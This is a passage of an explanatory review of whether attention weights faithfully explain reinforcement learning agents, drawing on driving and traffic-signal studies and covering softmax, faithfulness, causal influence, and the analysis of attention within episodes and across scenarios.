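# Attention weights as explanations of reinforcement learning agents: change during an episode, consistency across similar states, and causal influence

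## What is an attention weight in a reinforcement learning agent, and what is it supposed to explain?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In many current agents, a neural network picks the actions, and people can't tell from the thousands of numbers inside it why, say, a driving agent braked. Some of these networks contain an attention layer, which computes a non-negative number, the attention weight, for each part of the input. This weight sets how strongly that part feeds into the later layers. Attention weights are easy to record and plot, and many researchers present them as the reasons for the agent's actions.

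Some descriptions of attention assume that a large weight marks something relevant to the agent's decision. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines attention as a mechanism that lets an agent focus on the relevant parts of its observations and ignore the rest, and lists interpretability among the benefits. Whether the heavily weighted parts affected the decision has to be tested, and the answer may depend on where the attention layer sits in the network and what its weights multiply.

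### An agent at an intersection

In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained an agent to drive a simulated car across a four-way intersection. The task is a simple example that includes all the elements of reinforcement learning.

The state is what the agent observes at one moment. Here it is a list of up to 15 vehicles, each with two numbers for position, two for velocity and two for heading. Each number in the list is one state dimension. The action is what the agent does next. This agent can go slower, change nothing or go faster, while a separate controller does the steering. The reward is the number the agent receives in return: 1 when it drives at maximum speed, 0 when it drives more slowly, and −5 when it crashes.

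A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Here, the neural network estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes each of the three actions now, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, made up of time steps. A scenario is the starting situation and its surroundings, which in this simulator means vehicles with random positions, speeds and destinations. The same trained agent can drive through many scenarios, and in each one its attention weights change from one time step to the next.

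In this literature, "traffic" can mean vehicles on roads or data in a mobile network. *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) involves both. Its agent observes vehicles on a road grid but controls only the data traffic. The state contains the vehicles' positions and speeds, their demand for data, the quality of each radio link and the load on each base station. Each action assigns every vehicle to a base station and allocates blocks of radio spectrum. The reward is a penalty that grows when an urgent message arrives too late or a video stream runs too slowly.

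### Softmax and the closed budget

An attention layer first computes a score for each part of the input, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into weights:

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For example, the scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. All three weights are positive, and they sum to 1.

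Because the weights always sum to 1, one of them can rise only if others fall. Suppose the third score climbs from 0 to 2 while the other two stay the same. The weights become roughly 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the first part of the input has lost more than a third of its weight. Someone who tracked only the first weight over time might conclude that this part of the scene had become less relevant to the agent, when only the third score had changed.

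Each attention weight is a share of a total that is always 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. An agent's weights add up to 1 both in an empty street and in a near-collision, so the total doesn't indicate how much is going on. The size of a share also depends on the number of parts. An even split gives each part a weight of 0.33 with three parts, 0.07 with 15 vehicles, and less than 0.004 with 280 parts. A weight of 0.05 is therefore small among three parts but very large among 280.

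### The feature gate

The simplest of the three designs in use is the feature gate, which Sun and colleagues place at the front of their network agent. Write the state as a vector s with d entries. The layer computes

α = softmax(W s + b)

where W is a d-by-d table of numbers and b a list of d numbers, both of which the agent learns in training. It then multiplies each state dimension by its own weight:

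s̃ᵢ = αᵢ · sᵢ

The rest of the network receives s̃ instead of s. The weights from the example above would turn a three-dimensional state with values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 into about 0.53, 0.12 and 0.08.

Each weight here applies to one state dimension, such as the load on one base station or the x-coordinate of one vehicle. Several dimensions describe each vehicle, and each dimension has its own weight. Because W mixes all the entries of s, each weight depends on the whole state. For example, a change in one vehicle's speed can alter the weight on a base station's load even if the load stays constant.

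Sun and colleagues write that α "directly explains feature importance" during operation. The formula supports only the narrower claim that α is the factor by which the gate scales each dimension.

### Ego-attention

Leurent and Mercat adopted attention for a different reason. They needed a network that could handle any number of cars at an intersection, listed in any order, whereas a standard network takes an input of fixed length and treats the first vehicle in the list differently from the second. The readable weights were an added benefit.

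Their layer works on vehicles instead of single dimensions. An encoder first turns each vehicle's numbers into a longer vector, the same encoder for every vehicle. From the vector of the controlled car (the ego-vehicle) the layer computes a query, q₀. From the vector of every vehicle i, the ego-vehicle included, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. All of these are linear projections that the agent learns. The score of vehicle i is the dot product of the query with that vehicle's key, divided by the square root of their length d_k, and the weights follow by softmax:

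αᵢ = softmaxᵢ( q₀ · kᵢ / √d_k )

output = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N

The layer divides each dot product by √d_k because the dot product of two random vectors varies more as the vectors gain dimensions. Without this division, vectors with many dimensions would produce extreme scores, and softmax would give nearly all the attention weight to one vehicle. In this agent d_k is 32, so the divisor is about 5.7.

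In ego-attention, the network computes a query only for the ego-vehicle. The more common self-attention would compute a query for every vehicle and produce a table of weights between all pairs of vehicles, whereas ego-attention produces a single row. Each weight applies to a vehicle's whole description, so a large weight on the car from the left does not show whether its speed, position or heading produced the high score. The weight also multiplies vᵢ, a vector the network computes from that description, whereas the feature gate multiplies the observed quantity itself.

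The agent has two attention heads, which are copies of the same layer with different learned projections. The weights in each head sum to 1, so every vehicle has two weights at each moment, and these can differ. A linear layer combines the outputs of the heads, and the network adds the result to its encoding of the ego-vehicle, the car the agent controls. Information about that car therefore also reaches the decision through a path that no attention weight measures.

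### Cross-attention from learned queries

The third design handles far longer inputs. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, study driving agents built on the Perceiver, an architecture that compresses a long list of inputs into a short list of vectors. The input at each time step consists of 280 tokens:

| Kind of token | Number | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
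| Controlled vehicle, at 5 moments | 5 | 2% |
| 8 nearest other road users, at 5 moments each | 40 | 14% |
| Points on the road | 200 | 71% |
| 5 traffic lights, at 5 moments each | 25 | 9% |
| Waypoints on the planned route | 10 | 4% |

The keys and values come from these tokens, much as in ego-attention. The queries do not come from the scene at all. They derive from 16 vectors that the agent learned during training and that stay the same in every scene thereafter. Stacking the queries in a matrix Q and the keys in a matrix K gives the usual formula,

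A = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d_k )

with d_k = 16 and one row of 280 weights for each query in each head. Every row sums to 1.

Each weight in A links one learned query to one token, such as a particular neighbouring car at one of the five recorded moments. The 16 queries have no assigned meanings, and a chart with 16 rows of 280 weights per head would be hard to read, so Benabdelouahad and colleagues average the weights over heads and queries. This leaves a single row of 280 weights, which they add up within each kind of token to get the attention mass on other road users, on road points, and so on. They checked that these masses summed to 1, within one part in a million, at each of 3,676 time steps.

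Averaging the weights and adding them up both lose information. If one query gave a nearby car a weight of 0.9 and the other fifteen gave it nothing, the average would be about 0.06, the same as if all sixteen had given it a weight of about 0.06. The sums also depend on how many tokens of each type there are. A layer that spread its weights evenly would put 71% of the total on road points simply because there are 200 of them, so a chart in which the road has the largest share may not show that the layer favours road points over other tokens. Four further layers then mix the 16 compressed vectors before the agent acts, and the recorded weights do not cover that mixing.

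### Attention weights and saliency maps

Some papers use "attention" to mean something other than attention weights. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses it for saliency maps, which it tracks as game-playing agents train. A saliency map is a picture that shows how important each part of the input is. Researchers compute it from outside the agent, so the agent doesn't need an attention layer.

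Beylier and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Gradient methods calculate how steeply the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each input. Perturbation methods change parts of the input, such as some of the pixels, and record what happens to the output, which takes many runs of the network for a single picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs, under rules that keep the total constant.

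An attention weight is a number the network uses in computing an action from a state, whereas a saliency value measures or estimates how the output depends on an input. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) blurs this distinction. It classes both saliency methods and attention layers as feature-level explanation, and describes one agent's attention module as "producing saliency maps". The two may coincide, but they can also differ, which is why researchers often use one to check the other.

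Their different origins have also led to a dispute over whether attention weights are intrinsic or post-hoc explanations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls an explanation intrinsic if the policy is readable by design, such as a set of rules, and post-hoc if researchers produce it after training. Attention weights look intrinsic because they are part of the network. But most of the network remains unreadable even when one layer can be read, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, class the inspection of attention weights as post-hoc. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim, and that a method with this label has to pass the same tests as any other.

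### Three readings of one chart

Suppose the intersection agent slows down, and a chart of one attention head shows a weight of 0.67 on a car coming from the left, 0.24 on a car ahead and 0.09 on the ego-vehicle. A reader can interpret this chart as supporting at least three different claims.

The chart's weight of 0.67 on the left-hand car can be read as three different claims. The first is that the layer multiplied that car's vector by 0.67 in its weighted sum, which is true by construction. The second is that the agent slowed down because of that car and would have acted differently without it, which the chart does not establish. The third is that a competent driver would also worry most about that car. This claim is about drivers' judgment, so it could be true even if the agent slows down at every intersection regardless of who is coming.

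Benabdelouahad and colleagues make only the first claim. They ask how the choice of reward shapes the weights, which they call a question about representation, and acknowledge that the weights may not reflect the causal chain from input to output. Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) go further in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*. They built agents that divide a mobile network's capacity among classes of service, and they argue that the explanations are faithful because the weights shown to the operator are the same ones the agents use to choose an action.

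This argument is too broad. Every parameter in a neural network takes part in choosing the action, so the argument would count any of them as a faithful explanation. Displaying the weights the agent actually uses rules out an explanation that comes from a separate program unrelated to the decision, but it does not show that the input with the largest weight had the largest effect on the action.

Before attention was used to explain reinforcement learning agents, people already assumed that the inputs it routed most strongly caused a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found this assumption, usually unstated, throughout research on language models, where readers took the words with high weights to be responsible for the output. They derived two predictions from it: the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights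 should lead to a different output. Neither prediction held reliably in the recurrent text models they tested.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, causal influence and consistency

An explanation of an agent's action is faithful to the degree that it describes what determined the action, and plausible to the degree that it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two. They illustrate the danger of confusing them with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

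Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. So when a study finds that people perform better with an explanation, or say they like it, that is evidence of usefulness and plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. This matters for traffic, where people have firm views about which car a driver should watch.

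Causal influence is the change in the agent's action that results from changing one part of its input and holding the rest fixed. To measure it, a researcher must intervene by changing an input or a weight. At the intersection, one could delete the left-hand car from the state, run the network again and compare the two actions. Kadem and Zheng state that observing weights without intervening cannot establish causality.

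Even this definition leaves choices open. Deleting the car may change the estimated reward of all three actions and still leave "slower" with the highest estimate. The car's influence is then zero if measured by the chosen action and positive if measured by the estimates. Because the weights must sum to 1, deleting the left-hand car also triples the weights on everything that is left, with the remaining scores of 1 and 0 now giving weights of 0.73 and 0.27. "Holding the rest fixed" therefore applies to the other inputs but not to their weights. Jain and Wallace met the same difficulty with text. They froze the attention weights when computing gradients, to separate the effect of a word from its effect on the weights, but let the weights adjust when they removed words.

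Causal influence is a property of the agent, and a chart of attention weights is a faithful explanation of what mattered to the extent that large weights fall on the inputs with large causal influence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation short of the full network leaves something out and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They also point out that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the inputs contribute independently. This assumption can easily fail in traffic. If two cars are each enough to make the agent brake, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both will appear to have no influence.

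The same example shows why researchers disagree about how to score faithfulness. Comprehensiveness, a common score, measures how much the output changes when the inputs that the explanation ranks highest are removed, and a large change counts in the explanation's favor. Sufficiency measures the change when only those inputs are kept, and a small change counts in its favor. An explanation that names just one of the two cars fails the first test, because the agent still brakes for the other car, but passes the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established measures can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order. A report of "high faithfulness" is therefore a result on one particular measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the difficulty to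 the fact that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every score is a proxy with its own assumptions.

Consistency is how similar an agent's attention weights are across similar states. The idea draws on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption: if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The assumption applies only to similar decisions, so a large change in the weights is not a defect when two nearly identical traffic states require different actions.

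Fatehi and colleagues measure consistency as the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors of two similar states, averaged over many such pairs. Because weights are never negative, the cosine runs from 0 to 1, and it can stay high even when the weights change substantially. The two sets of weights from the softmax example, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), have a cosine of about 0.81, even though the third part of the input goes from the lowest weight to a tie for the highest. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that the weights are meaningful, because a layer that gave each of 15 vehicles a weight of 1/15 in every state would have a cosine of 1.

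## How does attention move during an episode?

An attention layer computes new weights at every time step, so researchers can record them through a whole episode and compare them with what happened on the road. Many claims about where driving agents attend are based on such recordings, often of a single episode that the researchers picked.

### Two meanings of "temporal attention"

Papers use "temporal attention" in two senses. In some agents, the attention layer assigns weights to past moments, so a large weight might fall on an observation from 0.3 seconds ago. In others, it assigns weights to parts of the present state, and "temporal" refers to how those weights change from one time step to the next.

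Fu, Gao and Wu (2020), in *When do drivers concentrate?*, trained an agent, ATD3, to follow another car and reproduce the speeds of real drivers from camera recordings of American roads. Its input is the last ten observations, 0.1 seconds apart, each with the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the gap between the two. Softmax gives the ten observations attention weights that sum to 1. For the one driver whose weights the paper plots, most of the weight fell on the latest eight observations. The weights were almost even in smooth traffic, but at two moments in the 40-second recording, when the car ahead braked suddenly, most of the weight shifted to the latest two or three.

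Fu and colleagues present this as a finding about human drivers. Their agent matches the recorded speeds slightly better than a similar agent without an attention layer (an error of 7.55% against 7.82%), but a network can reproduce a driver's speed without weighing the past as the driver does. The weights also don't separate the ten moments cleanly, because they apply to the internal states of a recurrent network, where the state for the latest moment also contains information from earlier ones.

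Both senses can apply to a single agent. The driving agents of Benabdelouahad and colleagues receive each neighbouring road user as five tokens, one per recent moment, so the attention mass on "other road users" mixes present and past. *Spatiotemporal Decision Transformer for Traffic Coordination* (2026) describes a traffic-signal controller that combines attention over neighbouring intersections with a model of past time steps.

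### An intersection in six frames

The practice of tracking a driving agent's attention weights on the current state through an episode goes back largely to Leurent and Mercat, whose ego-attention layer later studies copied. They trained their agent only on left turns, because a left turn crosses the most paths and has the lowest priority. The other cars in the simulator predict their neighbours' positions three seconds ahead, and when two cars are about to collide, the one without priority brakes.

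Leurent and Mercat compared ego-attention with two other networks, each of the three having roughly 30,000 parameters. They trained all three with the same algorithm for 4,000 episodes and repeated the training with 120 random seeds. A fully connected network, which received the vehicles as a list with fixed slots, learned to accelerate and often crashed. A convolutional network, which received the scene as a grid of cells two metres wide, learned to brake but drove on only after the intersection had emptied. The ego-attention agent also slowed down, but it used gaps in the traffic and earned the most reward.

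These results show that the design helped the agent drive, but not that the attention weights explain its driving. They also don't isolate the effect of the attention layer, because the input format and network type changed at the same time.

Leurent and Mercat displayed the weights as lines from the agent's car to every other vehicle, with width proportional to the weight and one colour per head. One head put its weight on vehicles coming from the left, and the other on vehicles ahead and to the right. Within those areas, both heads gave more weight to vehicles on course for a collision. The weight on a vehicle tended to grow as the vehicle came closer, and in one example the weight dropped as soon as an approaching car began to turn away.

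Their full episode has six frames:

1. The left-hand head has its weight on a car from the left, the other head on a car ahead.
2. The car from the left passes and stops being a threat.
3. The left-hand head's weight jumps immediately to the next car from the left.
4. The car ahead has passed, and the other head's weight moves to the agent's own car.
5. The agent waits for one last car from the left.
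6. The agent drives on, with the weight on its own car.

Two explanations fit the large weight on the agent's own car in the last frame equally well. The agent may now be concentrating on its own driving, or it may be that no other vehicle scored high. The second is possible because each head must distribute all its weight across a list that always includes the agent's own car.

Attention during the rest of the episode matches what Leurent and Mercat intended. Before reporting any results, they wrote that the agent should pay attention to vehicles that are close or that conflict with its route. This match makes the weights plausible, but it is not evidence that they are faithful.

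### The same pattern at a roundabout

In *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, Cao and Yun (2022) added a normalisation step to the same layer and tried it in two settings of the same simulator, an intersection and a two-lane roundabout. At the roundabout, the agent starts 125 metres to the south and has 13 seconds to leave by the second exit. It can change both lane and speed.

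In the roundabout episode they describe, most of the attention weight is first on cars from the left that could hit the agent. The agent waits for one of them to pass, and the weight moves to cars from the next entry. The weight is still on the surrounding vehicles when the agent enters. As the agent closes in on the car in front, the weight on that car grows, and it stays there after the agent leaves the roundabout. Finally, the weight returns to the agent's own car. Their intersection episode is much like the 2019 one, including the weight's return to the agent's car once the way is clear.

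So the pattern is not specific to one trained network. But the two studies use the same simulator and nearly the same layer, so they show it only under similar conditions. Cao and Yun also mix observation with explanation when they describe the frames. Readers can see in the picture that the weight returned to the agent's car, but the claim that it returned because the situation was "safe enough" is an interpretation.

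Each agent drove 10,000 test episodes, so the paper's account of attention can be compared with the driving results. DQN is the training algorithm. An episode counts as frozen when the agent neither crashes nor arrives in time.

| Outcome | Intersection, plain DQN | Intersection, with attention | Roundabout, plain DQN | Roundabout, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 56.9% | 14.6% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
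| Success | 29.2% | 52.6% | 34.0% | 83.9% |
| Frozen | 13.9% | 32.9% | 51.3% | 3.3% |

Cao and Yun suggest that freezing almost vanished at the roundabout because attention to the surrounding vehicles made the agent more confident. At the intersection, however, the attention layer more than doubled freezing. They call the reason unclear, but note that other cars sometimes crashed and blocked the road, and that the agent with attention then stopped while the agent without it drove into the wreck. Their account may well be right, but greater confidence would explain only the roundabout result, and no analysis of the weights tested that explanation.

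### Traffic signals over an hour

In traffic signal control, the attention layer weighs intersections instead of vehicles. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) puts one agent at each intersection of a road network. Each agent observes which direction has a green light and how many vehicles are in each lane, and its reward falls as the queues grow. Its attention layer assigns weights to its own intersection and the nearest neighbours, usually four, and the agent uses the weighted sum to choose the next green phase.

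Wei and colleagues ran a trained model on a 3-by-3 grid for 3,600 simulated seconds and recorded the central intersection's attention weights. During the run, they simulated the change from morning rush hour to evening by reducing traffic from west to east and increasing it from south to north. The central intersection's weight on itself was always the largest. Its weights on the neighbours to the north and south rose, and those on the neighbours to the east and west fell. They write that this movement "matches exactly with the change of traffic flow", but they support the claim with only two charts and give no correlation or other measure of fit.

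The layer computes its scores from vehicle counts, so the charts show that the weights respond to the counts, but even a perfect match would not show whether the signal would have changed differently without a given neighbour. The test design also makes a match easier to get, because traffic rose in one direction while it fell in the other. The weights sum to 1, so a rise in the north–south weights would have pushed the east–west weights down even if east–west traffic had stayed the same. Changing traffic in one direction at a time would have separated these effects.

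On a network of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan, vehicles took an average of 1,459 seconds to complete their trips with CoLight and 1,876 seconds with a graph network that treats all neighbours alike. This is some indirect evidence that weighing neighbours unequally helps an agent, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

### Ten seconds before a lane change

*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to interpret attention weights over time. Its agent drives on a simulated three-lane highway and controls throttle and steering directly. The agent observes its own car and up to six others: the nearest car ahead and behind in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. An ego-attention layer gives each of the seven cars a weight.

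Wan and colleagues first trained a plain network without attention, then had the attention agents imitate it, and finally trained those agents further by reinforcement learning. The two-head agent collected more reward than the versions with one and four heads. Over 100 test episodes, the attention agents generally drove more dangerously than the plain network. Their time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two cars would collide at their present speeds, fell below one second more often. However, the two-head agent travelled farthest without a crash. Wan and colleagues conclude that adding attention "skews the model towards being riskier drivers", and they chose the two-head agent for their analysis partly because it was more cautious than the other two attention agents.

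This result matters for safety and for explanation. Adding an attention layer changed how the agent drove, so the layer's weights can't explain what the network without it would have done.

The first analysis covers the 10 seconds before each lane change. It plots the weight on the leading car in the target lane against the distance to that car, separately for left and right changes and for each starting lane. The weight was higher when the car was closer, and it varied more at short distances. The analysis has no matching plots for 10-second stretches in which the agent stayed in its lane, so the pattern may be specific to lane changes or may occur whenever a car is close.

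The second analysis follows one lane change, from the right lane to the middle. In both heads, the weight on the car ahead in the lane to the left rose as the agent prepared to move and peaked during the change, while the weight on the car ahead in the agent's own lane declined. Wan and colleagues explain that the first weight rose because the agent needed to find a gap, and the second declined because the car ahead in its own lane no longer mattered much. Both explanations are reasonable, but the weights sum to 1, so the rise alone could have caused the decline.

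The curves are also hard to interpret because their labels, such as "left leader", describe positions relative to the agent. Once the agent has crossed into the middle lane, the car that was its left leader becomes the leader in the agent's new lane. A curve for one position can therefore follow two different cars, and a sudden change in it may reflect the relabelling.

### Causal graphs from attention weights

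Wan and colleagues accept that attention weights may be unfaithful and that reading them doesn't reveal why the agent acted, so they applied Iterative Causal Discovery, which infers a graph of causal relations from statistical dependencies. The method tests whether two quantities are still related once others are taken into account, and removes the link between them if they are not.

As input they used the attention weights from the 10 seconds before each lane change. From the attention matrix A they computed

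K = A Aᵀ,  ρᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ · Kⱼⱼ)

and treated ρᵢⱼ as the correlation between vehicles i and j. For left lane changes, the graphs linked the agent's car to the leader and the follower in the left lane. For right lane changes, they linked it mainly to the right-hand leader. The graphs also contained links between other vehicles that Wan and colleagues regard as spurious. They then ran a version for time series with three points, five seconds before the lane change, at the change and five seconds after. Here the agent's car depended on the leader and the follower in the target lane at the moment of the change, and they call the temporal causal relationship firmly established.

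The graphs can't support that conclusion because they contain only attention weights, not the agent's steering. The point labelled as the agent's car stands for the weight on that car, so an arrow to it from the left leader relates the weights on the two cars. If the weights misrepresent what determined the steering, the graphs do too. Nobody removed or moved a car in the simulator to see whether the agent would still have changed lanes.

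As printed, the formula also doesn't subtract each weight's average, so it doesn't measure whether two weights rise above and fall below their averages together, as a correlation normally would. Suppose one car has a weight of 0.3 at three moments and another has 0.2 at all three. Neither weight changes, so there is nothing to correlate, yet the formula gives K₁₂ = 0.18, K₁₁ = 0.27 and K₂₂ = 0.12, so ρ₁₂ = 1. If the calculation followed the printed formula, two cars could look strongly related merely because both had steady weights.

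### Step-by-step readings in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still record attention step by step, but some make weaker claims about what it shows. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) studies a roadside computer that controls automated cars at an intersection. It calls the attention weights "a useful cue" for analysing which vehicles the controller emphasises in different situations.

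Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network in Autonomous Driving*, compress the surrounding vehicles into a few learned vectors early in the network. They acknowledge that this makes attention maps harder to extract but argue that better performance makes up for it. Their results are mixed. At the intersection, their agent drove faster than an ego-attention agent (8.2 against 6.9 metres per second), but 43% of its test episodes ended early, compared with 27% for the ego-attention agent. The ego-attention agent also earned slightly more reward on average both there and on the highway, although this difference was much smaller than the variation between test runs.

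Researchers also follow saliency maps through an episode, and sometimes call them attention. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes "context-dependent attention patterns" in an agent that plays the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The important pixels were on the lower parts of cars and their shadows when opponents were near, and on treelines and the vanishing point on straights. These maps come from integrated gradients, a saliency method that sums the network's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

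The most detailed recent record of attention weights comes from Benabdelouahad and colleagues, who logged them ten times a second for up to eight seconds per scenario. In one scenario that they plot in full, the attention mass on other road users rises in dangerous phases and falls in calm ones, while the mass on road points moves the other way. In a chart of the raw masses, the 200 road points take about 52% of the total and hide most of this movement. Dividing each mass by its number of tokens shows that, in the agent whose reward penalises closeness to other vehicles, a single road-user token receives five to eight times the weight of a single road point during danger.

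### Measuring the movement

Most of these studies describe the movement in words. A simple number for it is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights between two time steps:

dₜ = ½ · Σᵢ | αᵢ(t) − αᵢ(t−1) |

This distance is the share of the total weight that moves between parts of the input. It is 0 when no weight changes and 1 when all the weight moves to parts that had none. If the weights go from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.42, 0.16, 0.42), the distance is 0.33, so a third of the weight has moved. In the intersection episode, the jump from one left-hand car to the next would produce a high value, and the slow growth of weight on an approaching car would produce a series of low values.

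This distance depends on the length of a time step, so figures from an agent that acts ten times a second aren't comparable with figures from one that acts once a second. Each weight must also belong to the same object at both steps. If the simulator re-sorts its list of vehicles, or the leader in the left lane becomes the leader directly ahead, the distance can be large even though the weight on every car has stayed the same.

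Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread at one moment:

H = −Σᵢ αᵢ · log₂ αᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one part of the input has all the weight, and log₂ n when n parts share it equally. In the example above, it rises from 1.19 to 1.47 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three parts. Benabdelouahad and colleagues computed entropy over their five groups of tokens, where the maximum is 2.32 bits. The average rose slightly, from 1.770 bits in calm phases to 1.803 in dangerous ones, although they had thought the agent might narrow its focus in danger, which would lower the entropy. They attribute the rise to weight moving from the road, the largest group, to other road users, a small one, which made the shares more even.

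So entropy can rise while attention shifts towards the vehicles that pose the danger. Entropy also stays the same when two cars swap weights. If those weights are 0.67 and 0.09, the step-to-step distance is 0.58. The two measures work best together, because the distance shows how much weight moved and the change in entropy shows whether it became more concentrated.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) introduces an "attention change rate" for shifts in attention over time and reports that it is higher in agents that learn only from their current policy's experience. The paper gives neither a formula nor any values for this rate. Its saliency maps come from agents at five points in their training on a platform game, so the changes it describes happen over the course of training rather than within an episode.

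### What a single episode can establish

One episode can show that a pattern occurs. The six frames at the intersection show that attention weight can shift from car to car as the traffic moves, and a single counterexample would refute a claim that it always does. An episode can also expose faults, such as a head whose weight never leaves a parked car.

Even one frame supports a limited causal conclusion about Leurent and Mercat's agent, because information about other vehicles reaches the decision only through the weighted sum. If a car's weight is close to zero in both heads, deleting that car would barely change the output, provided its value vector isn't unusually large. A large weight alone doesn't show how much deleting the car would change the output.

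When the attention weight on a car drops at the same moment the agent speeds up, the timing is not enough to show that one caused the other. The network computes the weights and the action from the same state, and an approaching car's distance, speed and danger to the agent all change at once. The weight and the action can therefore change together because both respond to the car's approach, even if neither affects the other.

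One episode also cannot show how common a pattern is. Leurent and Mercat report rewards for 120 training runs, but not how many of the resulting agents divided left and right between their attention heads. Cao and Yun use attention lines to describe two episodes that both end well, although their agent crashed in about one in seven tests at the intersection. A recording of one of those crashes would be more informative, since it could show whether the weight was on the car that the agent hit. Benabdelouahad and colleagues recorded one agent that put more weight on other road users as danger rose in one scenario but less in another, so a reader who saw only one of the two plots would misunderstand that agent.

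## What appears when attention is measured over many scenarios?

An agent's attention may shift toward danger in one episode and away from it in the next, so a fair description requires counting how often each happens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues, writing in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, tried to do this for three driving agents. They ran two of the agents through 50 recorded traffic scenarios and the third through only three. The agents share an architecture, training data and a random seed, but differ in the reward they learned from. Their attention weights therefore provide evidence on whether attention to other road users rises with the risk of a collision, and whether the reward changes what an agent attends to.

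### Three rewards

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) describes the simulator and training software that the study builds on. Each scenario replays real traffic recorded in San Francisco or Phoenix, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. For the first second, every vehicle typically follows the recording. The agent then sets one car's steering and acceleration ten times a second for up to eight seconds. The other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the agent does. The episode ends early if the agent's car collides, runs a red light or leaves the road.

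| Agent | Name in the study | What the reward contains |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Basic | Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights |
| Route agent | Minimal | The same penalties, a bonus for progress along the route and a penalty for leaving it |
| Proximity agent | Complete | Rewards for navigation as well, plus a penalty whenever the time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds |

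The reward also changes how an agent drives. Charraut and colleagues trained agents on rewards like the first two in the table, with three random seeds each. Both kinds of agent completed about 97% of their episodes without a violation, but those with only safety penalties covered 79% of the human driver's distance, and those with a route bonus covered 165%. So two agents that start from the same scenario can soon be in quite different traffic.

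### From 280 weights to five shares

Benabdelouahad and colleagues reduce the layer's weights to five attention masses, one for each kind of token. With 16 queries and H heads, the mass on category c at time t is

a_c(t) = (1 / 16H) · Σ_heads Σ_queries Σ_(tokens j in c) A_j(t)

The study compares the mass on the eight nearest road users with a score for collision risk that runs from 0 to 1.

The five masses describe how the layer mixes the tokens, but not how much that mixture affects the later layers. *Perceiver* (2021) describes the original version of this architecture, in which the network adds the learned vectors to the attention layer's output. Part of what the later layers receive therefore comes from training rather than from the scene, and the attention weights don't measure how large that part is.

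Averaging can also lose a lot of information. *EWAM* (2026), which presents a robot controller trained on recorded movements instead of reward, adds up attention by source in the same way but separately for each layer. In the first ten layers, the queries that produce the robot's movements put 75.4% of their weight on the instruction and the current image. In the middle layers, predicted future video frames receive more weight, and in the deepest layers most of the weight goes to the planned movements. A single average over all layers would hide these changes. The driving agents' 16 queries may similarly attend to different parts of the scene, and if so, their average doesn't describe any individual query.

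### Why pooling time steps misleads

To find out whether attention rises with risk, the obvious method is to put the time steps from all episodes into one list and compute a single correlation. This can give the wrong answer even if attention rises with risk in every episode. A small constructed example has two episodes of three time steps each:

| | Risk | Attention mass on other road users |
|---|---|---|
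| Episode A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Episode B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 |

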